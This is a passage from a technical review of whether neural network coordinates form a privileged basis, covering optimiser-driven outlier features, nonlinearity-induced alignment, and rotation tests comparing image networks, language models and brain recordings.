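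Kornblith and colleagues argue for less invariance, because gradient descent is sensitive to scale and networks trained from different random starts end up with similar large principal components. A measure that ignores scale therefore discards real information. Their objection seems right for comparing networks. Lee and Kondor's theorem covers only the last layer, just before a linear readout, and does not apply to MLP activations, where the nonlinearity fixes the axes. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, note that the next layer can undo any rotation in a purely linear network, but they found that retraining the later layers of an image network could not undo one.

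We also cannot determine by algebra whether the network uses a direction that separates the classes. Emneby and colleagues looked for the direction that Meta's language model Llama-2-7B uses for a person's year of birth. They fitted probes with and without a ridge penalty on 8,000 prompts. Then they replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. The error was 13.7 for the probe without a penalty, the same as with no intervention. It was 7.1 for the ridge probe, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained specifically for this purpose. The comparison favours ridge a little, because they chose its penalty using this same error.

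The penalty-free probe nevertheless predicted the birth years best. On Llama, some of its advantage is probably overfitting, since it had 4,096 weights and was tested on the same prompts it was fitted to. But the pattern was the same in a toy transformer where every possible input of up to eight tokens could be listed, which rules out sampling noise. In that model, the penalty-free probe relied on directions with a variance of about $10^{-8}$, almost at right angles to the ones that affected the output. The difference axis in the two-coordinate example has 2% of the variance and all of the signal. The network might depend on that axis or barely use it, and $t$ would be the same in either case.

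## Training experiments: what makes some axes special

Training affects whether a class difference lies on a single stored coordinate. Several groups have studied this by changing one part of the architecture or the training procedure and checking whether the native axes still stand out from arbitrary directions.

They start from the rotation argument, in which rotating the residual stream by $R$ and adjusting the weights gives a twin network with the same behaviour. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) extends the argument to training. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ reads from the stream, and $G$ is its gradient, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. The twin has the matrix $WR^\top$ and the gradient $GR^\top$. One step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with step size $\eta$ gives the twin

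$$WR^\top - \eta\,GR^\top = (W - \eta G)R^\top$$

which is exactly the rotated version of the updated original. If both networks see the same data in the same order, their outputs agree at every step. Provided the random starting weights favour no axis either, SGD gives the stored coordinates no special status.

Most language models are trained with a different optimiser, Adam. For each weight separately, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and changes the weight by $-\eta\,m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. On the first step, this division reduces each entry of the gradient to roughly its sign. Ignoring the minus sign, a gradient of (3, 4) produces a step along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam steps along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old axes, so the twins move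 in different directions from the first step.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) measured this in transformers, using a related symmetry inside the attention heads. Under gradient descent, the twins differed only by rounding error. Under Adam, they separated at the first step, and by the end of training the weight products that determine attention differed by 56%. Singh also points out that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam. Adam therefore favours the stored axes as a set, and we can't predict from this argument which of them will stand out.

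### Outlier coordinates

In trained models, a few residual stream coordinates do stand out. Tim Dettmers had reported coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other, and Elhage and colleagues reproduced the effect in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates. Over 131,072 tokens of test text, 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer produced at least one outlier, which they defined as a value with magnitude above 6.

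Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also computed the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. They treated the $d$ entries of one token's vector as a sample with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, calculated

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

and averaged over many tokens. If every feature points in a random direction, each feature contributes roughly Gaussian values to the coordinates. Sums of Gaussian values are Gaussian too, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. The trained model's kurtosis was far higher, but after a fixed random rotation of the same activations it was almost exactly 3. A few extreme values are enough to cause this. If 1,279 entries are Gaussian with variance 1 and the last entry is 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

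Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the heavy tails in the activations, including LayerNorm. LayerNorm depends on the axes in two ways, since it subtracts the average over a token's coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. They trained a model without the subtraction and with one scale for all coordinates. It performed as well as the original, and the tails of its activations were, if anything, heavier.

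Another possible explanation was floating-point arithmetic. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might help. If so, rotating the trained model should damage it. Elhage and colleagues rotated all the weights at random, and test loss changed much less than it varied between training runs with different random seeds.

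Precision could still matter for the gradients during training, so the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. One model applied the same rotation whenever a layer read from the stream and undid it whenever a layer wrote back, so all its layers computed along one set of axes while the stream used another. The other model used a different rotation for every read and write. Both reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model.

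| Model | Kurtosis in the stored residual stream | Kurtosis at the input to the MLP's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | far above 3 | far above 3 |
| Shared rotation | about 3 | similar to the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | about 3 | slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

Outliers thus form along the axes in which the layers store their weights, and they become large only when the layers share those axes. The equal losses are also good evidence that the model doesn't need the outliers. After ruling out other explanations, Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes. They had not trained a model without Adam, however, and they acknowledged that an unidentified mechanism might be involved.

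### What a kurtosis of 3 leaves open

Kurtosis describes only the axes along which it is measured, so a value of 3 does not prove that no basis is privileged. In the shared-rotation model, the residual stream has a kurtosis of 3 along the recorded axes, but applying one fixed rotation reveals a heavily privileged set of axes.

The kurtosis test can fail even on the right axes. Suppose each of 1,280 coordinates carries exactly one feature, and the features have Gaussian values. Every axis then has its own meaning, but the kurtosis is still 3. Elhage and colleagues mention this exception but expect it to be uncommon, because many features are probably sparse, meaning that they are zero on most inputs. So although a kurtosis well above 3 is evidence that the axes are special, a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule that out.

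### Replacing Adam

The direct test is to train the same model with Adam and with SGD plus momentum, which treats all rotations alike. A 12-million-parameter transformer is small enough to train both ways on TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic children's stories. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of its activations rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the outliers weren't missing because of too little training. This is strong evidence for one small model on easy text, though Adam and SGD differ in more than their treatment of the axes.

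He, Noci and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* using SOAP, an optimiser that rotates each weight matrix into axes computed from its own gradients, runs Adam there, and rotates back. SOAP still scales each coordinate individually, but along different axes. In 130-million-parameter transformers, it greatly reduced the outliers. Rotating the axes also worked for AdaFactor, a relative of Adam. The outliers were measured along the stored axes, so SOAP might in principle have moved them to other axes. However, each matrix has its own changing set of axes, much like the model with independent rotations, so a new set of axes common to all layers seems unlikely.

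He and colleagues also found that the architecture matters. They built a transformer block without the usual normalisation layers, with other changes to keep training stable, and tested it in 125-million-parameter models. The figures below come from runs with the same learning rate. Their version of kurtosis first averages each coordinate's squared values over tokens and has a minimum of 1, so its values aren't comparable with the figures above.

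| | AdamW (a standard variant of Adam) | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard block with LayerNorm | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Block without the usual normalisation | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Changing the optimiser cut the kurtosis by a factor of 10 to 12, and changing the block cut it by a factor of 4 or 5. This need not contradict Elhage and colleagues' finding that LayerNorm wasn't what made some axes special, because they kept the normalisation and removed only its dependence on the axes. Outliers also appeared in He and colleagues' experiments with that kind of normalisation, even when it had no learned parameters. Normalisation seems to make outliers more likely without tying them to particular axes.

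Further evidence that Adam makes some axes special comes from the constant $\epsilon$ in its update rule. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the steps less dependent on each weight's own history. In a 7-billion-parameter model, raising it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ lowered the peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but the model also learned markedly more slowly. The effect was weaker at 125 million parameters, where the peak kurtosis fell from 61.4 to 43.6.

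### Muon and outlier-free pretraining

Muon is a newer optimiser whose steps don't depend on the choice of axes, so rotating the gradient rotates the update in the same way. It takes the running average of a weight matrix's gradients, writes it as $U\Sigma V^\top$ (its singular value decomposition) and updates the weights along $UV^\top$, which gives every direction in the decomposition equal strength. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), practitioners typically still use Adam for parameters such as embeddings and biases, so a model described as "trained with Muon" has usually been trained partly with Adam.

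Park, Lee and colleagues tested this at a larger scale in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025). They wanted to store models in very few bits, which outliers make difficult. They trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, varying the optimiser, the scales in the normalisation layers, and an extra learned matrix that mixes the coordinates of the embeddings.

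| Optimiser for most weights | Optimiser for embeddings | Normalisation scale | Extra embedding matrix | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | one per coordinate | no | 1,819 |
| Muon | Adam | one per coordinate | no | 1,575 |
| Muon | Muon | one per coordinate | no | 361 |
| Muon | Adam | one per coordinate | yes | 703 |
| Muon | Adam | one shared | no | 67 |
| Muon | Adam | one shared | yes | 0.04 |

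Replacing Adam everywhere except in the embeddings lowered the excess kurtosis by only 13%. Replacing it there as well lowered the excess kurtosis by 80%, to 361, which is still enormous. This makes it harder to attribute the outliers to Adam alone. Per-coordinate scales in the normalisation layers seem to be enough to sustain outliers, but Adam may still have been training those scales. They are vectors, and Muon works on matrices, so Park and colleagues would have left them to Adam if they followed the usual practice. In that case, sharing one scale would have removed both a source of axis-dependence in the architecture and some of the remaining use of Adam.

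Part of the improvement in the last row of the table may come from changing the axes, as in the rotated models of Elhage and colleagues, because the extra matrix spreads any outliers in the embeddings over many coordinates. Still, a language model can evidently do without outliers. With all three changes, the model averaged 41.4 across ten benchmarks at full precision, against 41.5 for the Adam model, and a longer run on a trillion tokens stayed free of outliers.

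Other recent evidence is more limited. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon for fine-tuning, and Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks but slightly higher kurtosis on another. *μnit Scaling* (2025) reports outliers at every model size from 1 to 13 billion parameters under the standard way of scaling weights, and none in the corresponding places under an alternative scheme, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. On the whole, the later work confirms that coordinate-by-coordinate optimisation is a major cause of outliers in the residual stream, but undermines the claim that it is the only cause.

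The effect also depends on what the experimenter rotates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trains a 124-million-parameter transformer less well after a random rotation of the whole parameter space, and *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found the same for a GPT-2 model of similar size. The rotated models of Elhage and colleagues, however, trained as well as unrotated ones. This is probably because a global rotation mixes weights from across the network, while Elhage and colleagues rotated only the activations that pass between the stream and the layers. Adam appears to benefit from the way weights are arranged within the network, but the outliers in the stream look like a by-product.

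### Why large values arise at all

An optimiser that treats coordinates separately can explain why large values sit on single axes, but not why the network has them. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) proposes that they serve to shrink a token's other entries. Normalisation divides the token's vector by its overall size, so one very large entry makes all the others smaller. If 1,023 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 100, dividing by the root mean square reduces the ordinary entries to about 0.3. When the architecture included a gate that could do this rescaling directly, activations stayed small throughout training.

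The two explanations fit together fairly well. For a normalisation without per-coordinate scales, only the length of the vector matters, so a large value spread over all 1,024 coordinates would shrink the rest of the signal as much as one concentrated in a single coordinate. Rescaling can explain why the outliers are large, and Adam can explain why they sit on single coordinates. The SGD result supports only the explanation based on Adam, because a kurtosis near 3 shows that no coordinate dominates but doesn't rule out a dominant direction at an angle to all the coordinate axes.

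He and colleagues derive an identity that makes this exact. Let $X$ be a table of $n$ tokens and $d$ coordinates, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Write $\mathbf{c}_i$ for its columns and $\mathbf{x}_a$ for its rows. With their definition of kurtosis,

$$n^2 d\cdot\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j}(\mathbf{c}_i^\top\mathbf{c}_j)^2 = \sum_{a,b}(\mathbf{x}_a^\top\mathbf{x}_b)^2$$

The right-hand side depends on how similar the token vectors are to one another, and rotating the coordinates doesn't change it. When the tokens are nearly alike, both sides are large. The left-hand side can be large either because a few coordinates dominate (the first term) or because many coordinates overlap (the second term). Rotating the activations moves the total from the first term to the second. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, the layer with the highest kurtosis (above 1,000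 at its peak) also had the most similar inputs, with an average similarity that peaked above 0.8. Token similarity also matters for massive activations and PC1, which the reanalyses of trained models examine.

### Nonlinearities and neurons

For neurons, the nonlinearity makes the stored axes special whatever the optimiser. *Toy Models of Superposition* studies how this affects features in very small networks. An example with two features and two neurons shows the incentive to align features with neurons. If each feature has its own neuron, ReLU passes both unchanged. Suppose instead that the features lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and only the second is active, with strength 1. ReLU changes the activations from (0.71, −0.71) to (0.71, 0). Measured along each feature's direction, the second feature's strength falls from 1 to 0.5 and the first's rises from 0 to 0.5.

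When the toy models had more features than neurons and the features were often active together, neurons tended to specialise, and the less important features were not represented. When the features were sparse, several shared a neuron, since they seldom interfered with one another. A privileged basis therefore encourages features to align with neurons, but whether they do depends on how many features there are and how often they occur together.

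In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested whether the nonlinearity itself causes alignment. In ordinary networks, the nonlinearity acts along the stored axes, so its effect can't be distinguished from that of the axes themselves. Bird separated the two with activation functions that act along other directions. In one example, a layer of 24 neurons had a nonlinearity acting along 48 directions, few of which coincided with a stored axis. The networks were small autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, in this case small images, through a narrow middle layer. Bird trained them using gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation, so neither Adam nor LayerNorm could be responsible for any alignment.

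The method works like a rotating spotlight. It takes two of the special directions, sweeps a beam through the plane between them, and records at each angle $\theta$ the fraction of activation vectors inside the beam:

$$f(\theta) = \frac{\text{number of vectors with } \cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{b}(\theta)) \geq 0.9}{\text{number of vectors}}$$

Here $\mathbf{b}(\theta)$ is the direction of the beam, and a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. If activations cluster around the special directions, $f$ rises each time the beam passes one. Before training, $f$ was very low. After training, it rose and fell as the beam passed the directions of the nonlinearity. Bird found no alignment with the stored axes when the nonlinearity used different directions. The measured layer had no nonlinearity before it, so the clustering came from the learned weights and not from a nonlinearity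 squashing the values.

This is convincing evidence that a nonlinearity can create alignment without Adam. It also shows that the two effects are separate, since no nonlinearity acts directly on the residual stream. But the alignment was uneven. At its peak, the beam captured about 90% of the data in some planes and almost none in many others. Small image autoencoders are also very different from language models, where many more features have to share each neuron.

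### A proposal about the predicted token

In a 2026 forum post about a preprint, Guda uses "privileged" in a different sense, arguing that some directions in the residual stream are special because of what the model is about to output, in addition to any fixed axes that training creates. The analysis removes the direction associated with the model's predicted token, then ranks the remaining directions by how much variation between prompts lies along each. Scrambling the few directions with the most variation changed the first generated token for 64% of prompts. Scrambling the next group usually left the first several tokens unchanged, and after scrambling 12 random directions, the text diverged only after about 23 tokens on average.

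These results are interesting but are weak evidence for a new kind of privilege. Directions with more variation carry more of the signal, so scrambling them should do more damage whether or not they are related to the prediction. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular, so the angle of 84 to 87 degrees between the prediction direction and the main axes of variation is not as striking as Guda finds it. The study also lacks a control that repeats the analysis starting from a token the model does not predict. It covers a good range of models, but it has a single author and has not been independently replicated.

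### Large values and meaning

None of the outlier experiments tests whether an axis is meaningful. Kurtosis compares the coordinates of one token with each other, whereas an association test compares one coordinate across many texts. A coordinate with the value 20 on every token of every text would produce a kurtosis of about 74 each time but carry no information about the input. Another coordinate might never exceed 1 and still separate sport texts from the rest perfectly.

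Bird makes a similar point about clustering. Alignment over a whole dataset suggests that neurons may respond to individual concepts, but showing that they do requires dividing the data into meaningful categories and checking whether each has its own neuron. Bird reports some such neurons in the small autoencoders. Rotation tests can check whether the native axes of larger trained networks line up with concepts better than rotated axes do.

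## Rotation tests on trained networks

A rotation test compares the stored axes of a trained network with axes drawn at random. The analyst records a table $X$ of activations and scores how well single columns match a target, such as a labelled concept, the units of another network or the responses of a brain area. The analyst then multiplies $X$ by a random rotation $Q$ and scores the columns of $XQ$ the same way. The rotation preserves every distance between activation vectors, so a change in the score can only come from the choice of axes. If the stored axes are arbitrary, the score for $X$ should look like another draw from the scores for randomly rotated axes.

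The result of a rotation test depends on the target. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have equal variance and the target equals the first one, the best single-axis correlation is 1, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees lowers it to 0.71. If the target is the sum of the two coordinates, the same rotation raises the best correlation from 0.71 to 1. So a rotation test can show that the stored axes suit a particular set of targets better than random axes do, but it can't show that they are meaningful in general.

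Several studies also rotate the axes gradually. In many dimensions, a rotation turns each of a set of perpendicular planes by its own angle. The partial rotation $Q^\alpha$ turns each plane by a fraction $\alpha$ of its angle, so $\alpha = 0$ keeps the native basis and $\alpha = 1$ gives the full random rotation.

### Concepts in image networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made an early comparison by eye. They looked at the images that produced the highest values on individual high-level units and on random weighted sums of those units, and concluded that the random sums were just as easy to interpret. They did not give a numerical score.

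Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion with an automatic count. Their method, Network Dissection, uses a collection of images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, mostly down to the individual pixel. For each unit $k$, it marks the image regions $M_k$ where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. It then compares them with the regions $L_c$ that carry the label for concept $c$, adding up over all images:

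$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since a unit and a concept that each cover 1,000 pixels need to share only 77 of them. A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

Zhou and colleagues applied the method to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise scenes. A full random rotation cut the number of detected concepts by 80%, and partial rotations cut it by less. When they repeated the full rotation ten times on two other trained versions of AlexNet, the number fell in both.

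The two scoring methods can give different results because they use different parts of the data. Suppose a layer sorts images into ten tight clusters, one per class. Along almost any direction, one cluster lies further out than the rest, so the top images all come from one class and look coherent. Network Dissection also checks whether the unit responds to the concept throughout the dataset and stays inactive elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues found a rotated axis that seemed from its top images to detect heads very consistently, but its IoU over all the images was lower than that of the best single unit.

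Their result is better evidence than a judgement by eye, but the 80% figure exaggerates how much alignment the rotation removed, because a modest drop in scores can push many units below the threshold at once. If 50 units each have an IoU of 0.05 with their own concept and rotation lowers every IoU to 0.035, the scores fall by 30% but the number of detectors falls from 50 to zero. The count also depends on the list of concepts, since a unit that responds to something without a label is not counted.

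Neither study shows that the stored axes are the best ones available. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) automated the inspection of top images by scoring each direction on the average visual similarity of its top five images. In an early layer of a ResNet50 image network, 256 directions from a clustering algorithm scored higher than the 256 neurons. The algorithm groups images with similar activation vectors and uses the centre of each group as a direction, so some of this advantage is built into the method. Still, neurons may well be better than random directions and worse than well-chosen ones.

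### Where the rotation happens

Zhou and colleagues also checked that rotation preserves the information in the layer. They froze AlexNet up to its last pooling layer, then reinitialised and retrained the layers above it. Accuracy went from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. This is expected from the algebra, since the next layer's weights can compensate for the rotation.

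Brown and colleagues put the rotation in a different place and found that retraining could not undo it. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They rotated the values of a layer just before its nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. The nonlinearity then acted along the wrong axes, and later layers could not recover what it removed. When they did this to one layer after another, the error rose about as much as if they had left those layers at random weights. Rotating a single layer also raised the error, especially in deeper layers.

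The two experiments are therefore compatible, because changing a layer's axes after the nonlinearity preserves its information, while changing them before the nonlinearity disrupts the computation. Brown and colleagues' result shows that a network needs suitable axes at its nonlinearities, but not that only one set would be suitable or that people could name what those axes represent.

### Matching the axes of two networks

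If training favoured one set of axes, separately trained networks should end up with similar neurons. Testing this requires a way to pair neurons across networks.

The simplest approach pairs each neuron in one network with the most similar neuron in the other, even if several neurons share the same partner. Khosla and Williams call this semi-matching and show that it favours wide networks. Suppose networks A and B have three neurons each, and no neuron in A resembles any in B. Network C has six neurons, which are copies of all the neurons in A and B. Semi-matching gives both A and B a perfect score with C, although A and B score zero with each other.

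Their soft-matching score avoids this by limiting how often each neuron can serve as a partner. With the columns of both tables centred and scaled to length 1, so that their products are correlations, it is

$$s(X,Y) = \max_{P}\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}_i^\top\mathbf{y}_j$$

where the weights $P_{ij}$ cannot be negative, each row of $P$ sums to $1/N_x$ and each column to $1/N_y$. Here $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the numbers of neurons. For networks of equal size, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. In the example, each neuron of A has a weight of 1/3 to give away, but its copy in C can accept only 1/6, so the score for A and C is 0.5.

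Khosla and Williams used the score on networks that classify small photographs. The match between two networks was highest in the native basis and fell as they rotated one of them, in both early and late layers. This held for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for two different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks trained on different image sets.

Brown and colleagues seem to contradict this, even though they also used ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. They paired neurons one to one and found that the average match stayed well below 1 and hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. Brown and colleagues took this as evidence that networks do not converge on a common set of axes.

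Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Khosla and Williams compared a trained network with a rotated copy of itself, which has the same geometry but different axes. An untrained network differs in both, and its neurons may match those of another untrained network because both compute simple functions of the same image. The rotated copy is therefore the better baseline for a question about axes. Both results can be true, since the axes of trained networks can match more than chance would produce while most of the detail still differs.

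Brown and colleagues also copied the first two blocks of one trained network into another and froze them. The neurons in the remaining layers then matched much better, both in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer. Some of a network's later axes thus seem to depend on what its early layers happened to learn.

### Twelve language models

The residual stream of a language model is a harder case, because no nonlinearity acts on it directly. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran rotation tests on the residual streams of 12 models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, from six families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Mamba, Qwen 3 and Pythia. They call every coordinate of the stream a unit or neuron. Mamba isn't a transformer, but it gave much the same results.

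They used semi-matching. For each target unit $j$, they found the coordinate $i(j)$ with the largest correlation, positive or negative, on one part of the inputs. They then measured the correlation of that pair on inputs they had set aside:

$$s = \frac{1}{d_Y}\sum_{j=1}^{d_Y}\sigma_j\,\rho\big(X_{i(j)}^{\text{test}},\,Y_j^{\text{test}}\big)$$

Here $d_Y$ is the number of target units and $\sigma_j$ is the sign of the correlation in the first part. De Varda and colleagues repeated the calculation for ten random rotations at each of ten values of $\alpha$ above 0. They also used gradient descent to search for the highest-scoring rotation, as an estimate of the best score possible with any set of perpendicular axes.

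The researchers first compared Pythia-160M with each of the 11 other language models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random start. They fed 627 sentences to all the models and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence. The average correlation was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The gap was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive for all 12 pairs. The two Pythia models matched best, with a native correlation of 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as it did for the other pairs. A shared architecture therefore raised the overall match without making the axes noticeably more alike.

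The second target was the human brain. Participants had read the same sentences in two experiments while a scanner measured activity in voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain many neurons. The analysis used the most reliable voxels in the brain's language areas and kept whole passages together when dividing the data, so that neighbouring sentences could not leak information. Rotation lowered the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. It fell for all 12 models in both experiments.

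These correlations are low partly because the brain recordings are noisy. The same voxel's responses in two sessions correlated on average at only 0.089 in the first experiment and 0.131 in the second. Most participants' responses were averaged over three sessions, and even then a perfect model of the voxel could reach only about 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.56 in the second. Noise lowers the native and rotated scores by the same factor, so the relative drops of 17% and 27% are more informative than the raw differences.

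The brain result depends somewhat on the matching rule. If only positive correlations count as matches, the gap in the second experiment becomes marginal. De Varda and colleagues trace this to the largest GPT-2 model, where all the coordinates in late layers rise and fall together. A voxel that falls when they rise has no good positive match among the stored coordinates, whereas a random rotation produces some axes that rise and some that fall. The sign of a residual stream coordinate has no special meaning, so counting both positive and negative correlations seems the better rule.

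### Linguistic features and the ceiling

The third kind of target was a property that people can name. Some tests paired a well-formed item with an ill-formed one. They covered the endings of invented words (the Wug test), 12 types of grammatical contrast from the BLiMP benchmark, and category membership, as in "caterpillars, and other insects" against "caterpillars, and other gems". De Varda and colleagues also used human ratings of 13,372 words for how strongly each relates to the senses and for its emotional qualities, such as pleasantness.

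| Property | Native minus random | Models with a positive gap | Score after optimised rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings (Wug) | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

The average gap was positive for each of the 12 grammatical contrasts but ranged from 0.003 to 0.045. It tended to be larger for irregular word forms and agreement than for contrasts that depend only on sentence structure.

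The optimised rotation beat the native basis in all 12 models on every target. De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical" because they score between the random and optimised ones. For the brain data, the native score is about a third of the way from the random score to the optimised one. With all voxels in the language areas included, the random, native and optimised scores were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in the first experiment, and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the second.

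For linguistic features, the ceiling is a very demanding standard. Any direction can serve as one axis of some rotation, so optimising the rotation for a single label amounts to fitting a linear probe. A native basis could reach the ceiling only if one stored coordinate did as well as the best probe. De Varda and colleagues checked that the ceiling didn't depend on fitting a new rotation for each property, and one shared rotation came within 0.015 of the separate ones. But the tests involve only 23 labels and ratings, while even the smallest models have 768 coordinates, so one rotation could easily give each property nearly its own axis. The large distance from the ceiling shows that probes find much more than single coordinates do, but it is little evidence of whether the stored axes are unusually poor.

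### Reading a small but consistent gap

If the axes were arbitrary, the expected gap would be zero, so a reliable gap of any size refutes that hypothesis. The agreement across models is good evidence that the gap is real, though the statistics overstate it a little. The 12 model pairs are not independent, since all of them include Pythia-160M and the four GPT-2 models share a design and training set. De Varda and colleagues report $p = 0.0005$, the smallest value their test can give with 12 pairs. Counting each family once would leave six positive results out of six, and the same test would then give $p = 0.03$. They also report a value below $10^{-60}$ for the decline with $\alpha$, but they calculated it by treating points along a smooth curve as separate observations.

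Most of the match still remains after rotation (0.25 out of 0.27). The score uses the best axis out of many, which alone produces sizeable correlations when two models have similar geometry, so the small drop does not mean that random axes are nearly as meaningful as stored ones. Suppose a model has 1,000 coordinates but its activations vary equally along only 200 directions. One random axis typically has a correlation of about 0.07 with a given target direction in that space, while the best of 1,000 random axes reaches about 0.24. The rotated score therefore measures the match that comes from searching many axes in a shared geometry, and the extra 0.021 depends on the stored axes.

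A few outlier coordinates could produce some of that extra part. Suppose 999 coordinates have variance 1 and one has variance 999. In the native basis, the outlier affects only its own axis. After a random rotation, it supplies about half the variance of a typical axis, which lowers that axis's correlation with any unrelated target by about 30%. Searching for the best axis recovers some of the loss, but a gap can remain even if the other 999 coordinates are no better than random directions. De Varda and colleagues removed the first token of each sentence, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because these tokens' huge activations had inflated the results. They also standardised the coordinates, which prevents the problem only if done before rotating, but they do not specify the order.

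Their results on Pythia models during training make a purely architectural explanation unlikely. For five model sizes, they compared pairs of models with different random starts at 29 points in training. The average gap was 0.003 before training, which was not reliably different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after about 60 billion tokens. This fits the explanation based on the Adam optimiser, though the experiment didn't vary the optimiser.

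The training results also help explain the disagreement about image networks. In all but the smallest Pythia models, the overall match between the two models rose early, then fell and only partly recovered, while the gap between the native and rotated scores slowly grew. Networks can therefore match less well overall while agreeing more on their axes. A comparison with untrained networks, like the one by Brown and colleagues, can't detect this without a rotated baseline.

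### Axes that recur and axes that carry a nameable property

Zhou and colleagues tested only whether axes have nameable content, while Khosla and Williams tested only whether axes recur across models. An axis can have either property without the other. Two models could both have a coordinate that follows the same odd mixture of word length, tone and topic, and this axis would recur even though nobody could give it a sensible name. Alternatively, one model could have a coordinate for sentiment and another could have one for verb tense, in which case both axes would be nameable but neither would recur.

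De Varda and colleagues found evidence for both in the same models. Their evidence on content is modest because it shows only that the best stored coordinate follows a property better than the best random axis, and that coordinate may respond to many other things too. They also fitted ridge probes for the same properties and found that, in every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates in the native basis than in rotated ones. This is a reason to expect methods that favour a few coordinates, such as the lasso, to work somewhat better before rotation than after.

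Two networks can represent the same things even when their axes match poorly. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows how superposition affects the score. If each neuron in one network carries a single feature and each neuron in the other mixes $n$ uncorrelated features equally, matched neurons can correlate at most at $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features. If one network pairs its features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and the other as (2, 3), (4, 5), matched neurons share one of their two features and correlate at 0.5.

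Longon and colleagues then trained pairs of toy networks on 64 artificial features. With 32 neurons, both networks in a pair represented nearly all the features, but almost every neuron combined the shared features in a way that no neuron in the other network closely matched. Replacing the neurons with sparse autoencoder directions raised the soft-matching score sharply for networks with 16 or 32 neurons, and by more than untrained autoencoders did. With 8 neurons it lowered the score, perhaps because those networks had fewer features in common. The correlation of 0.27 between language models is therefore a poor measure of how many features they share.

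Native axes appear to recur more strongly in perception than in language. De Varda and colleagues took their matching procedure from *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). They report that the earlier study found native axes match across systems better than rotated axes do, both in vision and hearing networks and in the sensory areas of the brain. They add that those native axes come much closer to the optimised ones than the axes of language models do. They suggest that language may require a model to reuse the same coordinates for many purposes. A simpler explanation for the artificial networks is that image networks usually apply a nonlinearity along their stored axes at every layer, whereas the residual stream has none. Running the same test on MLP activations would help distinguish the two explanations.

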